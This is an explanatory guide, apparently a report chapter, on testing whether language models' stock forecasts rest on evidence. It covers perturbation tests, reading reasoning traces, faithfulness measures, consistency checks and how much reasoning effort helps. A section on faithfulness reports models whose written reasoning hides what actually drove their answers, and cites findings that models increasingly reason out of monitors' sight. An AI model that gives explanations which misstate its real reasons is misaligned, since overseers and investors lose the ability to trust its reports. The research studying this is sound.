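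Some resistance to the evidence is reasonable. The arguments were invented and cited sources such as an internal memo, so a model that has training data about the company may discount them. Shares also rise more often than they fall over long periods, which could justify a mild lean towards buying. But the task was to decide from the evidence supplied, and a model that treats the stated figures as true should sell when they add up to a loss.

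The link between strong preferences and stubbornness is partly built into the measure. A model that chooses its preferred side 70% of the time already answers against it 30% of the time before anyone adds an argument, compared with 5% for a model that chooses it 95% of the time. Part of the apparent flexibility of GPT-4.1 and Gemini may therefore be inconsistency that they already showed when the evidence was balanced. This is a good reason to plot the whole curve, starting from the balanced case.

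The researchers also compared how GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek divided their probability between "buy" and "sell". On balanced evidence, DeepSeek put nearly all of its probability on one answer, while GPT-4.1 split its probability more evenly. When opposing arguments outnumbered supporting ones, DeepSeek's split became much more even and GPT-4.1's became less even. DeepSeek therefore responded to the evidence, even though its decision often stayed the same.

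Lee and colleagues doubt that their test suits reasoning models, which can add up the stated percentages and choose the larger total. A good score would then reflect arithmetic rather than a lack of bias. The scores of these six models are therefore a poor guide to most leading models, which now reason before they answer. A tester can make the arithmetic shortcut harder by replacing the stated price effects with mirrored facts.

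Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, gave the same balanced test to five open models but also recorded the direction of each model's preference, from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Scout leaned most strongly towards buying. The researchers could also shift a model's overall lean, without changing the prompt, by adding a constant to one of its internal values. In four of the five models, this moved the answers across almost the whole range from always selling to always buying.

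Adjusting the models to buy and sell equally often changed 29.6% of Qwen3-8B's decisions and 32.5% of Llama 4's. Those decisions had depended on the model's general lean towards buying or selling, not on anything about the company. A model that always buys half the stocks and always sells the other half would also get a signed score of zero, so a tester should report both scores.

### Forecasts from accounts without names or commentary

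Another test is to give the model a company's figures without any commentary. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement, with the name removed and the years relabelled as $t$ and $t-1$. The model had to predict whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. Because it had no commentary to repeat, it could do better than always giving the same answer only by using the figures or by drawing on memorised data about the company.

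The data covered 150,678 annual reports from 15,401 companies between 1968 and 2021. For 39,533 of these reports, the researchers could compare the model's forecasts with analysts' forecasts from the month after the accounts came out.

| Forecaster | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Last year's direction continues | 49.1% |
| GPT-4, simple instruction | 52.3% |
| Analysts, within a month | 52.7% |
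| Always predict a rise (full sample) | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step instruction | 60.4% |

Without step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 was less accurate than a rule that always predicts a rise. It beat that rule when told to identify changes in the accounts, calculate financial ratios, interpret them and then decide. The rule would also have beaten the analysts, although the comparison with them received most of the attention. GPT-4's real advantage was therefore its lead of about five points over the rule. A neural network that the researchers trained for this task did equally well, with 60.5% accuracy on the full sample.

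The analysts were also at a disadvantage, because they usually forecast profits without one-off items, while the researchers graded them on official profits. The results were similar without the cases where the two profit measures moved in different directions.

Memory is an unlikely explanation. When asked to name the company, GPT-4 was right in 0.07% of 10,000 cases and mostly offered famous names such as Tesla and Amazon. It identified the year 2.95% of the time. It could still have recognised a company's figures without being able to name the company. A more convincing check uses 2023 earnings, which companies published after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4 got 59.0% of those right, and the neural network got 59.1%.

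Other researchers have not found the same advantage. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024), GPT's forecasts of earnings per share had the right direction 49.3% of the time, and 47.7% when the prompt asked only for the direction. Analysts were right 71.1% of the time. The advantage may therefore not carry over to a different sample, period or prompt. This does not refute the earlier result, because analysts scored only 53% in that study, so the two tasks can't have been the same. *Caution Ahead* (2025) argues more broadly that language models reason very poorly with numbers and that look-ahead bias may explain much of their success in finance. Newer models calculate far better, so look-ahead bias is now the stronger objection.

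A model that forecasts accurately from accounts alone can use figures, but Hu and Zhao's false ratings give reason to doubt that it will still use them when they come with an analyst's opinion. To measure this, the tester writes one prompt with only Calder's revenue, debt and orders and another with the full note, then changes the 11% fall in orders to an 11% rise in both. If the forecast moves by 20 points with the figures alone and by 5 points with the note, the note has reduced the model's response to the change in orders by three-quarters.

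### Forecasts from past returns

A forecast can respond strongly to the figures and be worse as a result. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to perform over the following week. They gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for the same stocks, with the names removed, and asked it to rank them.

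People gave the latest week's return about three times as much weight as the previous week's, while GPT-4o gave it more than ten times as much. Both expected recent winners to keep winning, but prices tended to reverse over these short periods, so GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to the returns that followed. Memory can't explain the pattern, because the latest week's return had slightly more influence in simulated contests from March to November 2024, after the model's training cutoff, than in contests from 2023.

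The researchers then relabelled the same figures as quarterly changes in cash flow, and the rankings followed almost the same pattern. GPT-4o seems to have continued the series of numbers largely regardless of what they measured. It still relied heavily on the latest return when the prompt included revenue, profit margins, debt and other company data. Instructions to reason in steps or avoid known biases helped only a little. The best prompt, which told the model to first reflect on research about how investors extrapolate, reduced the effect by about 30%.

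Other models behaved similarly. GPT-4o's forecasts for the whole market had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In Khaybullina's experiment, replacing a falling share price with a rising one raised Phi-3.5-mini's score by 21 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 11.

GPT-4.1 favoured arguments that a trend would reverse, while the related model GPT-4o, given only returns, predicted that trends would continue. These results seem to conflict, but they may not, because the models and tasks differ. A tester who wants to know how a model treats price histories should supply price histories rather than infer the answer from how it responds to arguments about them.

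The experiment also shows why a flip rate should record which way the forecast moved. A tester who changed last week's return from −5% to +5% would have seen GPT-4o's ranking jump and might have counted that as a sound response to the evidence, even though the ranking had moved in the wrong direction.

### A correct probability and the wrong choice

With real companies, nobody knows the correct probability that a stock will rise. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, used an artificial investment for which it is possible to calculate one. In each round, a model chose between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either pays $10 or loses $10. A good stock pays $10 with a probability of 75%, and a bad stock does so with a probability of 25%. The model doesn't know which kind it has, but sees the stock's result after every round. After $n$ rounds with $k$ gains, the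 probability that the stock is good is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{\,n-2k}}.$$

After one gain in one round, $p$ is 0.75, and after two gains in two rounds it is 0.90. The stock's expected payoff is $10p - 5$, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when $p$ is above 0.8. To maximise its average payoff, a model should therefore keep the bond after one gain and switch to the stock after two.

Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 games of six rounds. Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described the memories it brought to mind, with a warning that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. After seeing a picture of two basketball stars in tears, the model described a memory of a lost championship and then chose the bond.

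The models' stated probabilities were close to the correct ones and hardly changed with the mood of the picture, but their choices did change. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups from most negative to most positive, and each step up made the model 1.68 percentage points more likely to choose the stock. Zheng reports a total difference of 16.8 points between the first and last groups, but they are nine steps apart, which gives about 15.

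The models also often chose the stock when their own probability was below 0.8, even without any pictures and even when the prompt told them to use only that probability. They earned less than they would have by following their own estimates. A preference for risk could explain some of these choices, but not why a cheerful picture made them more common. Both the effect of the pictures and the mismatch between probabilities and choices were smaller in the GPT-5 models.

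The probabilities were stable partly because of the order of the questions. When the model gave its estimate straight after describing the picture, the picture's mood slightly affected the estimate too. For a stock forecast, the safest approach is therefore to ask for the probability in a conversation that contains only the evidence. The user can then apply a fixed rule, such as buying only above a set probability, and compare the result with the model's own recommendation. If the two disagree, testing only how the probability responds to evidence would have made the recommendation look more trustworthy than it was.

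Zheng also ran a test closer to stock analysis, using real headlines. Zheng further trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on invented good financial news and another on invented bad news. Both then rated the same 2024 headlines about S&P 500 companies on a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The copy trained on good news gave an average rating of 0.20, and the copy trained on bad news gave −0.41. Their ratings differed more on ambiguous headlines and less on those with precise figures.

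## Reading the reasoning trace

The tests so far change a model's input and record what happens to the forecast. Most models also explain their forecasts in a reasoning trace, the written reasoning they produce before or with the answer. An investor will often read this trace first, and checking it takes a few minutes and needs no further runs of the model.

A reasoning trace contains claims about the company, such as "debt rose by half", which the tester can check against the source. Those claims are also given as the reasons for the forecast. No document about the company can confirm that they were the model's reasons, so the tester has to compare them with the results of the perturbation tests.

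### Marking the claims

1. Save the trace with the exact text the model read, and split the trace into single claims.
2. Mark each claim as a number, a reported fact, an opinion or unsupported, meaning that nothing in the source backs it.
3. Check the claims against the source. Recalculate the numbers, find the sentence behind each fact, and note whether the source already states each opinion.
4. List the important facts in the source that the trace leaves out.
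5. Write down the main reason the trace gives for the forecast, then look up what happened when the tester changed that fact.

The person marking the claims should finish before seeing the perturbation results, because anyone who knows that a model copied a rating will find its reasons unconvincing. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training. Several such claims in one trace are a good reason to ask the recall question about that company and date.

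Suppose the Calder note also says that the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 14% to 15%. The model rates the stock bullish and gives this invented explanation:

> The view is positive mainly because the operating margin improved from 14% to 15%. Net debt increased by 36%. Orders are lower than a year ago, but this looks like a pause. Management has been disciplined, and demand for industrial pumps is recovering.

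| Claim | Mark | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The margin rose from 14% to 15% | Number | Correct |
| Net debt rose by 36% | Number | Wrong: a rise from $90 million to $140 million is 56% |
| Orders are lower than a year ago | Reported fact | Correct, but without the size of the fall (11%) |
| The fall in orders is a pause | Opinion | The analyst's view, presented as the model's own |
| Management has been disciplined | Opinion | The analyst's view again |
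| Demand for industrial pumps is recovering | Unsupported | Nothing in the note says this |

The model made the debt error by dividing the $50 million increase by the new debt instead of the old. The two borrowed opinions are a warning, but the main reason in the trace is a correct figure from the note, so many readers would conclude that the forecast rests on evidence.

The tester then runs four versions of the note 20 times each:

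| Version of the note | "Bullish" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Placebo: one irrelevant sentence added | 17 |
| Margin falls from 14% to 9% | 17 |
| Rating changed from "a buy" to "a sell" | 3 |

A five-point drop in margin is bad news for a pump maker, but it changed the model's answers no more than the irrelevant sentence did. The rating changed most of them. The margin claim is true, but the margin is not why the model was bullish.

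If the traces from the "sell" version now give the rise in debt as the main reason, the model is fitting its reasons to the rating, since the debt figures were the same in every version. Lowering the margin in a copy of the note with no rating would show whether the model can use margins at all.

A reader can find wrong figures, copied opinions and missing facts by comparing the trace with the source. The trace can't show that the analysis was independent, because the model could have written the same explanation after weighing the company's margin or after simply adopting the rating in the source.

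### Errors and reasons in financial traces

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) contains the most detailed list of errors. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, who work at Spain's securities regulator, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index from 0 to 1 every month from April 2025 to January 2026. They sorted the reasoning errors into four classes. The last column of the table adds a way to catch each one.

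| Class of error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group, a different company | Open the source and check the name and date |
| Interpreting data | Turned a description of a company as "overvalued" into a price-to-earnings ratio of 22 | Find the number itself in the source |
| Calculating | Gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct total was 0.56 | Redo the sum |
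| Explaining and correcting | Acknowledged a wrong figure for return on equity, then kept using it | Check that the correction reached the final score |

The "overvalued" example matters most for anyone looking for copied opinions. The model turned someone's judgment into a precise figure, and a reader who didn't check the source for that figure would count it as evidence.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk list errors to look for but don't report how often they occur. They found fewer errors in later versions of the models, though all four classes were still present in January 2026. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, they count it as an error when a model treats a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, because a low ratio can mean that a stock is cheap. But it can also mean that investors expect profits to fall.

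One of their prompts had the models calculate the total from six categories with fixed weights. Sentiment made up 15% of the total, and analysts' views made up a fifth of sentiment, or 3% of the total. Since every measure ran from 0 to 1, going from the worst possible analyst view to the best should have raised the total by at most 0.03. A tester can also check the trace by reversing the analyst rating in a prompt like this. If the score moves by 0.20, well beyond its usual variation, the weights in the trace don't describe how the model reached its score.

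Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also tried to measure whether correcting the reasoning raises returns. Each month they bought the five stocks with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest. When they asked the model only for scores, the portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, indistinguishable from zero. The prompt with fixed weights raised this to 2.24%. When a person also reviewed the reasoning and had the model correct it, it rose to 3.04%.

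The extra gain from human review is weak evidence that the review helped. With review, the share of stocks that the models placed on the correct side of the index fell slightly, from 57.9% to 57.1%. Reviews could also continue after the first trading day of the month, when the portfolios' returns began to count. The reviewers used only earlier data, but they may have known which way prices had started to move. The gain could also easily be due to luck, because it comes from only ten months of returns on ten stocks.

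A trace also shows which financial measures a model considered. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* compares the measures GPT-4 used with those analysts use, across 7,114 earnings announcements. Forecast error was 16.8% lower when the two sets of measures overlapped more. The difference shrank to 5.6% after the researchers controlled for company size and the number of analysts following each company, so those two factors accounted for most of it.

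Choosing the same measures as analysts may help a little, but it doesn't show independent analysis, because a model can learn that choice from analysts' writing. The study also gives a reason to ignore a confident tone, since GPT-4's stated confidence did not reliably fall for announcements made after its training cutoff, whose results it could not have remembered.

Counting topics is a quicker way to summarise many traces. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage portfolios for 50 trading days in two markets, one with 15 American stocks and the other with bets on Polymarket. Another language model read each day's trace and recorded whether it mentioned current holdings, past prices or news. In both markets, the traces mentioned news most often, followed by past prices.

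A mention of news doesn't tell us how much it affected the decision, or whether it helped. To see whether the decisions depended on current information, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about 2%. In the stock market, decisions that were two days old did slightly better than fresh ones. The models may well have acted on the latest stock news, but there is little sign they gained from it.

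Individual traces from this experiment are more useful than the totals. When GPT-4.1 bought more technology stocks in August 2025, it cited "strong earnings momentum and positive analyst sentiment". A reader would mark the first reason as a reported fact that needs a supporting figure, and the second as an opinion. When an opinion is this explicit in a trace, the tester also knows exactly what to change in the next perturbation test.

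Software can do some of the checking. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) used language models to explain a separate statistical model's stock forecasts, and checked each claim against the evidence linked to it. When they moved the calculations and comparisons outside the language model, Qwen3-32B's score for agreement with the evidence rose from 0.696 to 0.996. Adding comparisons with similar past periods did not improve agreement, but people rated those explanations as more useful, so readers' ratings are a poor substitute for checking claims against the evidence.

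### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

A reasoning trace is faithful if it describes what determined the model's answer. An explanation can be fully consistent with the evidence and still be unfaithful, as the accurate margin claim in the Calder example is.

If an explanation gives a model's real criteria, it should help an observer predict what the model will answer in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. They gave a model a short profile, for example of an employee who might leave a company, and collected its answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted what it would answer about a profile that differed in one or two details. They did this once with the explanation and once without. The score is

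$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, so the explanation has removed a third of their errors.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was more capable. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information about its decision that an outsider can't work out from the answer alone. The results were similar when the observers read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for the user.

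Even so, most of the observers' errors remained. All five observers made the wrong prediction for between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and the reason given in its explanation was that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

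The same test works for a stock forecast. Someone who reads that Calder's margin is the main reason for a bullish rating will expect a lower rating when the margin falls to 9%. The model's rating stayed bullish, so the explanation was misleading.

The profiles in this experiment were short lists of facts and contained no opinions for the model to copy. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used a setting closer to financial news in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Their model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions about world events after reading news articles. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and checked whether the forecast and the trace changed.

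In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those cases (23%), the wording of the trace changed no more than it does between ordinary runs. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that articles often influence a forecast without affecting the written reasoning.

The true rate could be lower or higher than 23%. Each probability was an average of only three runs, and two such averages can easily differ by 0.05 by chance. When the difference was due to chance, the article had no influence, so there was no reason to expect the trace to change. But the researchers measured changes in wording, and a trace's wording can change without any mention of the article that influenced the forecast.

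The traces revealed the influence of false information much more often. The researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. In 81% of them, the model followed the article and cited it in at least one of its three traces. In another 15%, it mentioned the article but did not follow it. In only 2.5%, it followed the article without mentioning it in any trace. A reader of these traces could usually have identified the false source, which is useful because the model was so easy to mislead.

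Perhaps a false article stands out because it points to a new answer, while a genuine one often supports what the other articles already suggest. The results of *Lie to Me* (2026) fit this explanation. Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hints for 445 logic puzzles, and its traces acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If stock forecasts follow the same pattern, a trace is more likely to mention a false rating that clashes with the report than a true one that fits it. Users nearly always supply the true rating, and its influence would be harder to see in the trace.

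A model can also use what it remembers without showing this in its trace. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models told to ignore what they knew about later events with models that did not know about them. The gap was largest for reasoning models, although their traces contained the fewest signs of later knowledge. The recall test is therefore still needed when a trace never mentions the outcome.

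This problem may be growing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

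### Does more reasoning give better forecasts?

Many services let the user choose how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning costs more and produces a longer trace that looks more careful. The extra reasoning can help when the task involves calculation, as Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev found when GPT-4 forecast earnings from company accounts.

Reasoning helped much less on questions about news. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of their forecasting model answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning block. On 67% of the main test questions, its immediate answer matched the one it most often reached after reasoning. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

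Some of the disagreement between quick and reasoned answers in the other 33% is probably random variation, so it does not prove that reasoning changed the model's answer. When the researchers ran the 8-billion-parameter version repeatedly with full reasoning, at least a third of its answers differed from its most common one.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether extra reasoning earns money by having DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the same 100 American stocks on 241 trading days in 2024. The models worked from price and trading figures, news with company names, or news with the names removed. Within each comparison, only the reasoning setting changed. DeepSeek and GPT ran with reasoning off and at "low", while Gemini ran at "minimal" and "low" because its reasoning could not be turned off reliably.

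A simulated portfolio bought the ten stocks with the highest scores, bet against the ten with the lowest, and held each position for five days. Each purchase or sale cost 0.1%. The table shows how much "low" reasoning changed the daily return compared with the lower setting, in hundredths of a percentage point, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Figures only | News with names | News without names |
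|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to 19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to 9.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to 9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to 7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to 6.2) |

None of the nine comparisons shows a reliable gain, though Chen and Wang acknowledge that they can't rule one out. Even the narrowest interval, for GPT on news without names, allows for a gain or loss of about 11% over a year of trading. Chen and Wang decided in advance that a gain of 0.25 on this scale, or about 0.6% a year, would be worth having. One year of returns is far too little data to detect an effect that small.

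The GPT results also provide little evidence about reasoning, because the model hardly did any. At the "low" setting, it averaged about 92 reasoning tokens per request, or fewer than four for each of the 25 stocks in a request. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 per request across its three reasoning settings, so a label such as "low" can mean very different amounts of reasoning in different models.

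Chen and Wang then took 48 of the 241 dates and collected three sets of answers for each. On news without names, low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's daily return in all three sets, by an average of 0.090 percentage points (95% interval: 0.018 to 0.162), which they classify as harm. But one of the three sets came from the full-year experiment, where the same comparison showed a small gain over the whole year. The repeated runs make it unlikely that one unlucky set of answers caused the loss, but the choice of dates could have caused it.

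The repeats are more useful for showing that a single run can mislead. For GPT on the same kind of news, low reasoning raised the daily return by 5.8 in one set of answers and lowered it by 6.7 and 2.4 in the other two. A tester who stopped after the first set might have paid for extra reasoning because of a chance result. With named news, reasoning reduced the number of Gemini's responses that broke the required format from 54 to 14 out of 964, which made them easier to process but did not improve returns.

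*LiveTradeBench* points the same way, with weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no advantage in trading. The fairest comparisons are between related models. DeepSeek-R1 earned 2.1% on stocks, while the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 2.5%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B earned 1.8%, while the standard version earned 3.5%. However, the reasoning model o3 earned 6.0%, the second-highest return of all 21 models. The test lasted only fifty days and left out trading costs, so it can't settle whether reasoning models trade better.

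*When Reasoning Fails* (Sodha, 2025) reports a clearer loss, but the study's design makes it hard to interpret. Sodha compared GPT-5, limited to 512 reasoning tokens, with GPT-4o-mini, which did not reason before answering. Both models and two conventional statistical methods predicted the next day's returns for Indian stocks from price and volume indicators, with 5, 11, 21 and 36 stocks at a time.

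GPT-5's rankings got worse as the number of stocks grew, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed about as good. After trading costs, GPT-4o-mini's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.47 and GPT-5's had a ratio of −5.67. A version that blended GPT-5's forecasts had a ratio of −0.43. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, did best with 4.16.

The two language models differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. A Sharpe ratio above 4 from simple price indicators is also high enough to raise doubts about the trading simulation. GPT-5's decline may have happened because it ran out of tokens to reason with, since the fixed budget gave it about 100 tokens per stock when there were 5 stocks but only 14 when there were 36. Reading the traces might have shown whether it skipped stocks, cut its calculations short or reasoned badly about all of them, but Sodha did not record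 them.

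## Checking agreement across repeated questions and across models

A tester can also check a model's answers against each other. This needs neither a reasoning trace nor the outcome, so it can be done on the day of the forecast. If answers to the same question or to related ones are inconsistent, at least one is wrong.

With a single model, the tester first repeats the question, then rewords it, then reorders the documents, and finally asks logically linked questions. The order matters because the results of each check also include the variation measured by the earlier ones.

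### Repeating, rewording and reordering

Repeating the same prompt shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but a few runs give only a rough estimate. If a model answers "bullish" in 14 of 20 runs, its share of "bullish" answers over thousands of runs could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

Next, the tester rewords the question without changing what would count as a yes. "Will Calder's share price be higher on 31 August than on 31 July?" can become "Will Calder's shares rise in price between 31 July and 31 August?" Asking "Will Calder's shares earn a positive return in August?" would change the question, because a dividend can make the return positive when the price has fallen slightly.

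The tester then shuffles the documents. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites earlier work in which models weighted evidence differently depending on its position in the prompt. It also cites a 2026 study in which models followed the rules of probability only on average across different orderings, which is a good reason to average the answers over several orders. Four documents about Calder can appear in 24 orders, but four runs are enough to put each document in each position once. Every document should carry its date so that shuffling doesn't hide which news is the latest.

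### Asking linked questions

Suppose a model gives Calder's shares a 60% chance of any gain over the next month and, in a separate conversation, a 65% chance of a gain above 5%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every gain above 5% is also a gain. Together, the two answers would imply a −5% probability of a gain between 0% and 5%.

A trader could profit from this if the model treated its probabilities as fair prices. The trader sells the model a ticket for $0.65 that pays $1 if the gain is above 5%, and buys one from it for $0.60 that pays $1 on any gain. The trader keeps the $0.05 difference whatever the shares do. If they gain more than 5%, the two $1 payouts cancel out. If they don't gain, neither ticket pays. If they gain, but by 5% or less, the trader collects another $1. A set of bets that can't lose, like this one, is called a Dutch book.

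In the second failure, the model gives "up" a probability of 0.62 and "not up" a probability of 0.50, which add up to 1.12. The trader sells the model a ticket on each for $1.12 in total and pays out $1 whatever happens. This check uses "not up" rather than "down" because the price may not change, so the probabilities of "up" and "down" don't have to add up to 1.

Neither check shows which answer is wrong. A simple repair for the second failure is to convert the 0.50 probability of "not up" into a 0.50 probability of "up" and average it with 0.62, which gives 0.56.

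The tester should also average several runs before concluding that the model's logic is at fault. Lu and Zhang's noise floor was 0.06, so a contradiction of 0.05 between two single answers could easily be noise. An excess of 0.12 is less likely to be noise, but the tester should rerun that too.

### How often models contradict themselves

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ideas like these into ten checks. They measure each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee against a standard kind of automated market that used the model's probabilities as prices. For two opposite questions with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the profit is

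$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

A check fails if $V$ is at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for answers of 0.5 and 0.6. The pair 0.62 and 0.50 scores 0.015 and fails. The 60% and 65% pair scores about 0.003, so it would pass even though the two answers are logically inconsistent.

The table shows how often o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed four of the checks. The researchers took some questions from forecasting websites and generated others from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training cutoffs.

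| Check | Calder example | Rule | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Two wordings of "Will the price rise?" | Equal probabilities | 56% | 53% |
| Opposites | "Up" and "not up" | Add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Nesting | "Gain above 5%" and "any gain" | First no higher than second | 27% | 18% |
| Condition | "Orders rise"; "the price rises if orders rise"; "both rise" | First times second equals third | 41% | 66% |

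o1-mini failed the rewording check about as often as the check on opposites. Many of its contradictions may therefore come from unstable answers rather than a failure to understand "not". The low failure rate for nesting is also less impressive than it looks. That rule allows any gap in one direction, so random errors break it less often than they break a rule that requires equality.

Newer models still contradict themselves. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. The lead researchers work at a research lab of the investment firm Bridgewater. For each question, the team generated its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of nested questions. The probabilities for a question and its opposite should add up to 1. The squared error averaged 0.047,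 equivalent to missing that total by about 22 percentage points.

Averaging ten runs reduced the contradictions by 42% to 53%, depending on the type, so ordinary variation between runs explains a good part of them, but many remained.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports much better results, describing most of the models it tested as excellent on two consistency measures, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for chains of nested outcomes. The difference may come from how the questions were asked. A model that gives probabilities for all the outcomes of an event together can adjust them to fit one another. Filbry and colleagues therefore ask their linked questions both in separate conversations and in a single one, and treat the single conversation as the weaker test. Separate conversations are also closer to normal use, since an investor may ask whether a stock will rise at all and,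 a week later, whether it will rise by 5%.

### Are consistent models more accurate?

Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones generally had better (lower) Brier scores. The correlation between total inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. It was as high as 0.92 for the check on conditions, but for the check on opposites it ranged from 0.67 on the website questions to −0.36 on the news questions.

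Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, so part of this link reflects general ability rather than consistency itself. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.38 and 0.55, not far below the lower figures for consistency. The correlations also compare whole models, so they don't show that a consistent forecast about Calder is more likely to be right than an inconsistent one from the same model.

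Making a model consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts passed the targeted checks more often, but accuracy did not reliably improve. Yuan, Alur and colleagues compared several ways of fixing GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained model reads all the linked forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% |
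| Average of ten runs of the same question | −6.6% |
| Smallest changes that remove every contradiction | −2.8% |
| Trained model reads the forecasts without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The best method left some contradictions, but it could identify which of two conflicting forecasts had better evidence. For most users, averaging ten runs is the practical choice, because it gives about 70% of the best method's improvement and requires no training.

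A model that knows nothing can also pass the checks on rewording and opposites by answering 50% to every question, as Paleka and colleagues point out. The checks will become less informative as developers train models to pass them, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that several groups have begun to do so.

### Reading confidence from the answer's probabilities

Repeating a question many times is slow. For short answers there is a shortcut, which is to read the probabilities behind the answer, as in the recall test. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, asked GPT-4o whether news was good (A) or bad (B) for a company's stock, and read the probabilities of the two letters. Their measure, which they call inner confidence, is

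$$C = \left|\frac{P_A}{P_A + P_B} - 0.5\right|.$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.72 and B a probability of 0.18, the fraction is 0.80 and $C$ is 0.30. The fraction is close to the share of A answers over a very large number of runs, so one request is enough to estimate that share. This holds only if the model gives the letter before any reasoning. If it reasons first, the letter's probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write, and a single reading will usually understate how much the answer varies.

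The researchers first tested the measure on 100,000 news items published during trading hours between October 2023 and December 2024. They compared each answer with the stock's movement from open to close that day. GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time on the fifth of items where its inner confidence was highest, and 51% on the fifth where it was lowest.

This test doesn't fully measure forecasting. The items came out between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., so part of the price movement had already happened, and some articles may have mentioned it. A model could be confident and right because the article reported that the shares were falling.

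The second test avoids this by using overnight news and the following day's price movement from open to close. Each day, a portfolio bought stocks with good news and bet against those with bad news. The researchers set the boundary between high and low confidence each month, using only earlier results. The low-confidence group contained about 18% of the articles. The high-confidence portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 5.15, while the low-confidence portfolio had −0.39, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

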